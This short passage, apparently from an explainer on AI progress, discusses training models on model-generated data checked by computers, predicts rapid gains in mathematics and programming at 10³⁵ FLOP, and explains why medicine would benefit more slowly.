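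Models can generate more training data, and companies already use a lot of this model-generated data. Patel and Han did not test how much it can help. It should work best where a computer can check the results. For example, a developer could have a model attempt billions of mathematical proofs and train it on the correct ones. With 10³⁵ FLOP, progress in mathematics and programming might be extremely fast.

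Medicine would be slower to benefit. A model could propose a million drugs in an afternoon, but simulations of the body would need measurements researchers don't yet have, and patients in a trial would take as long to respond as they do now.
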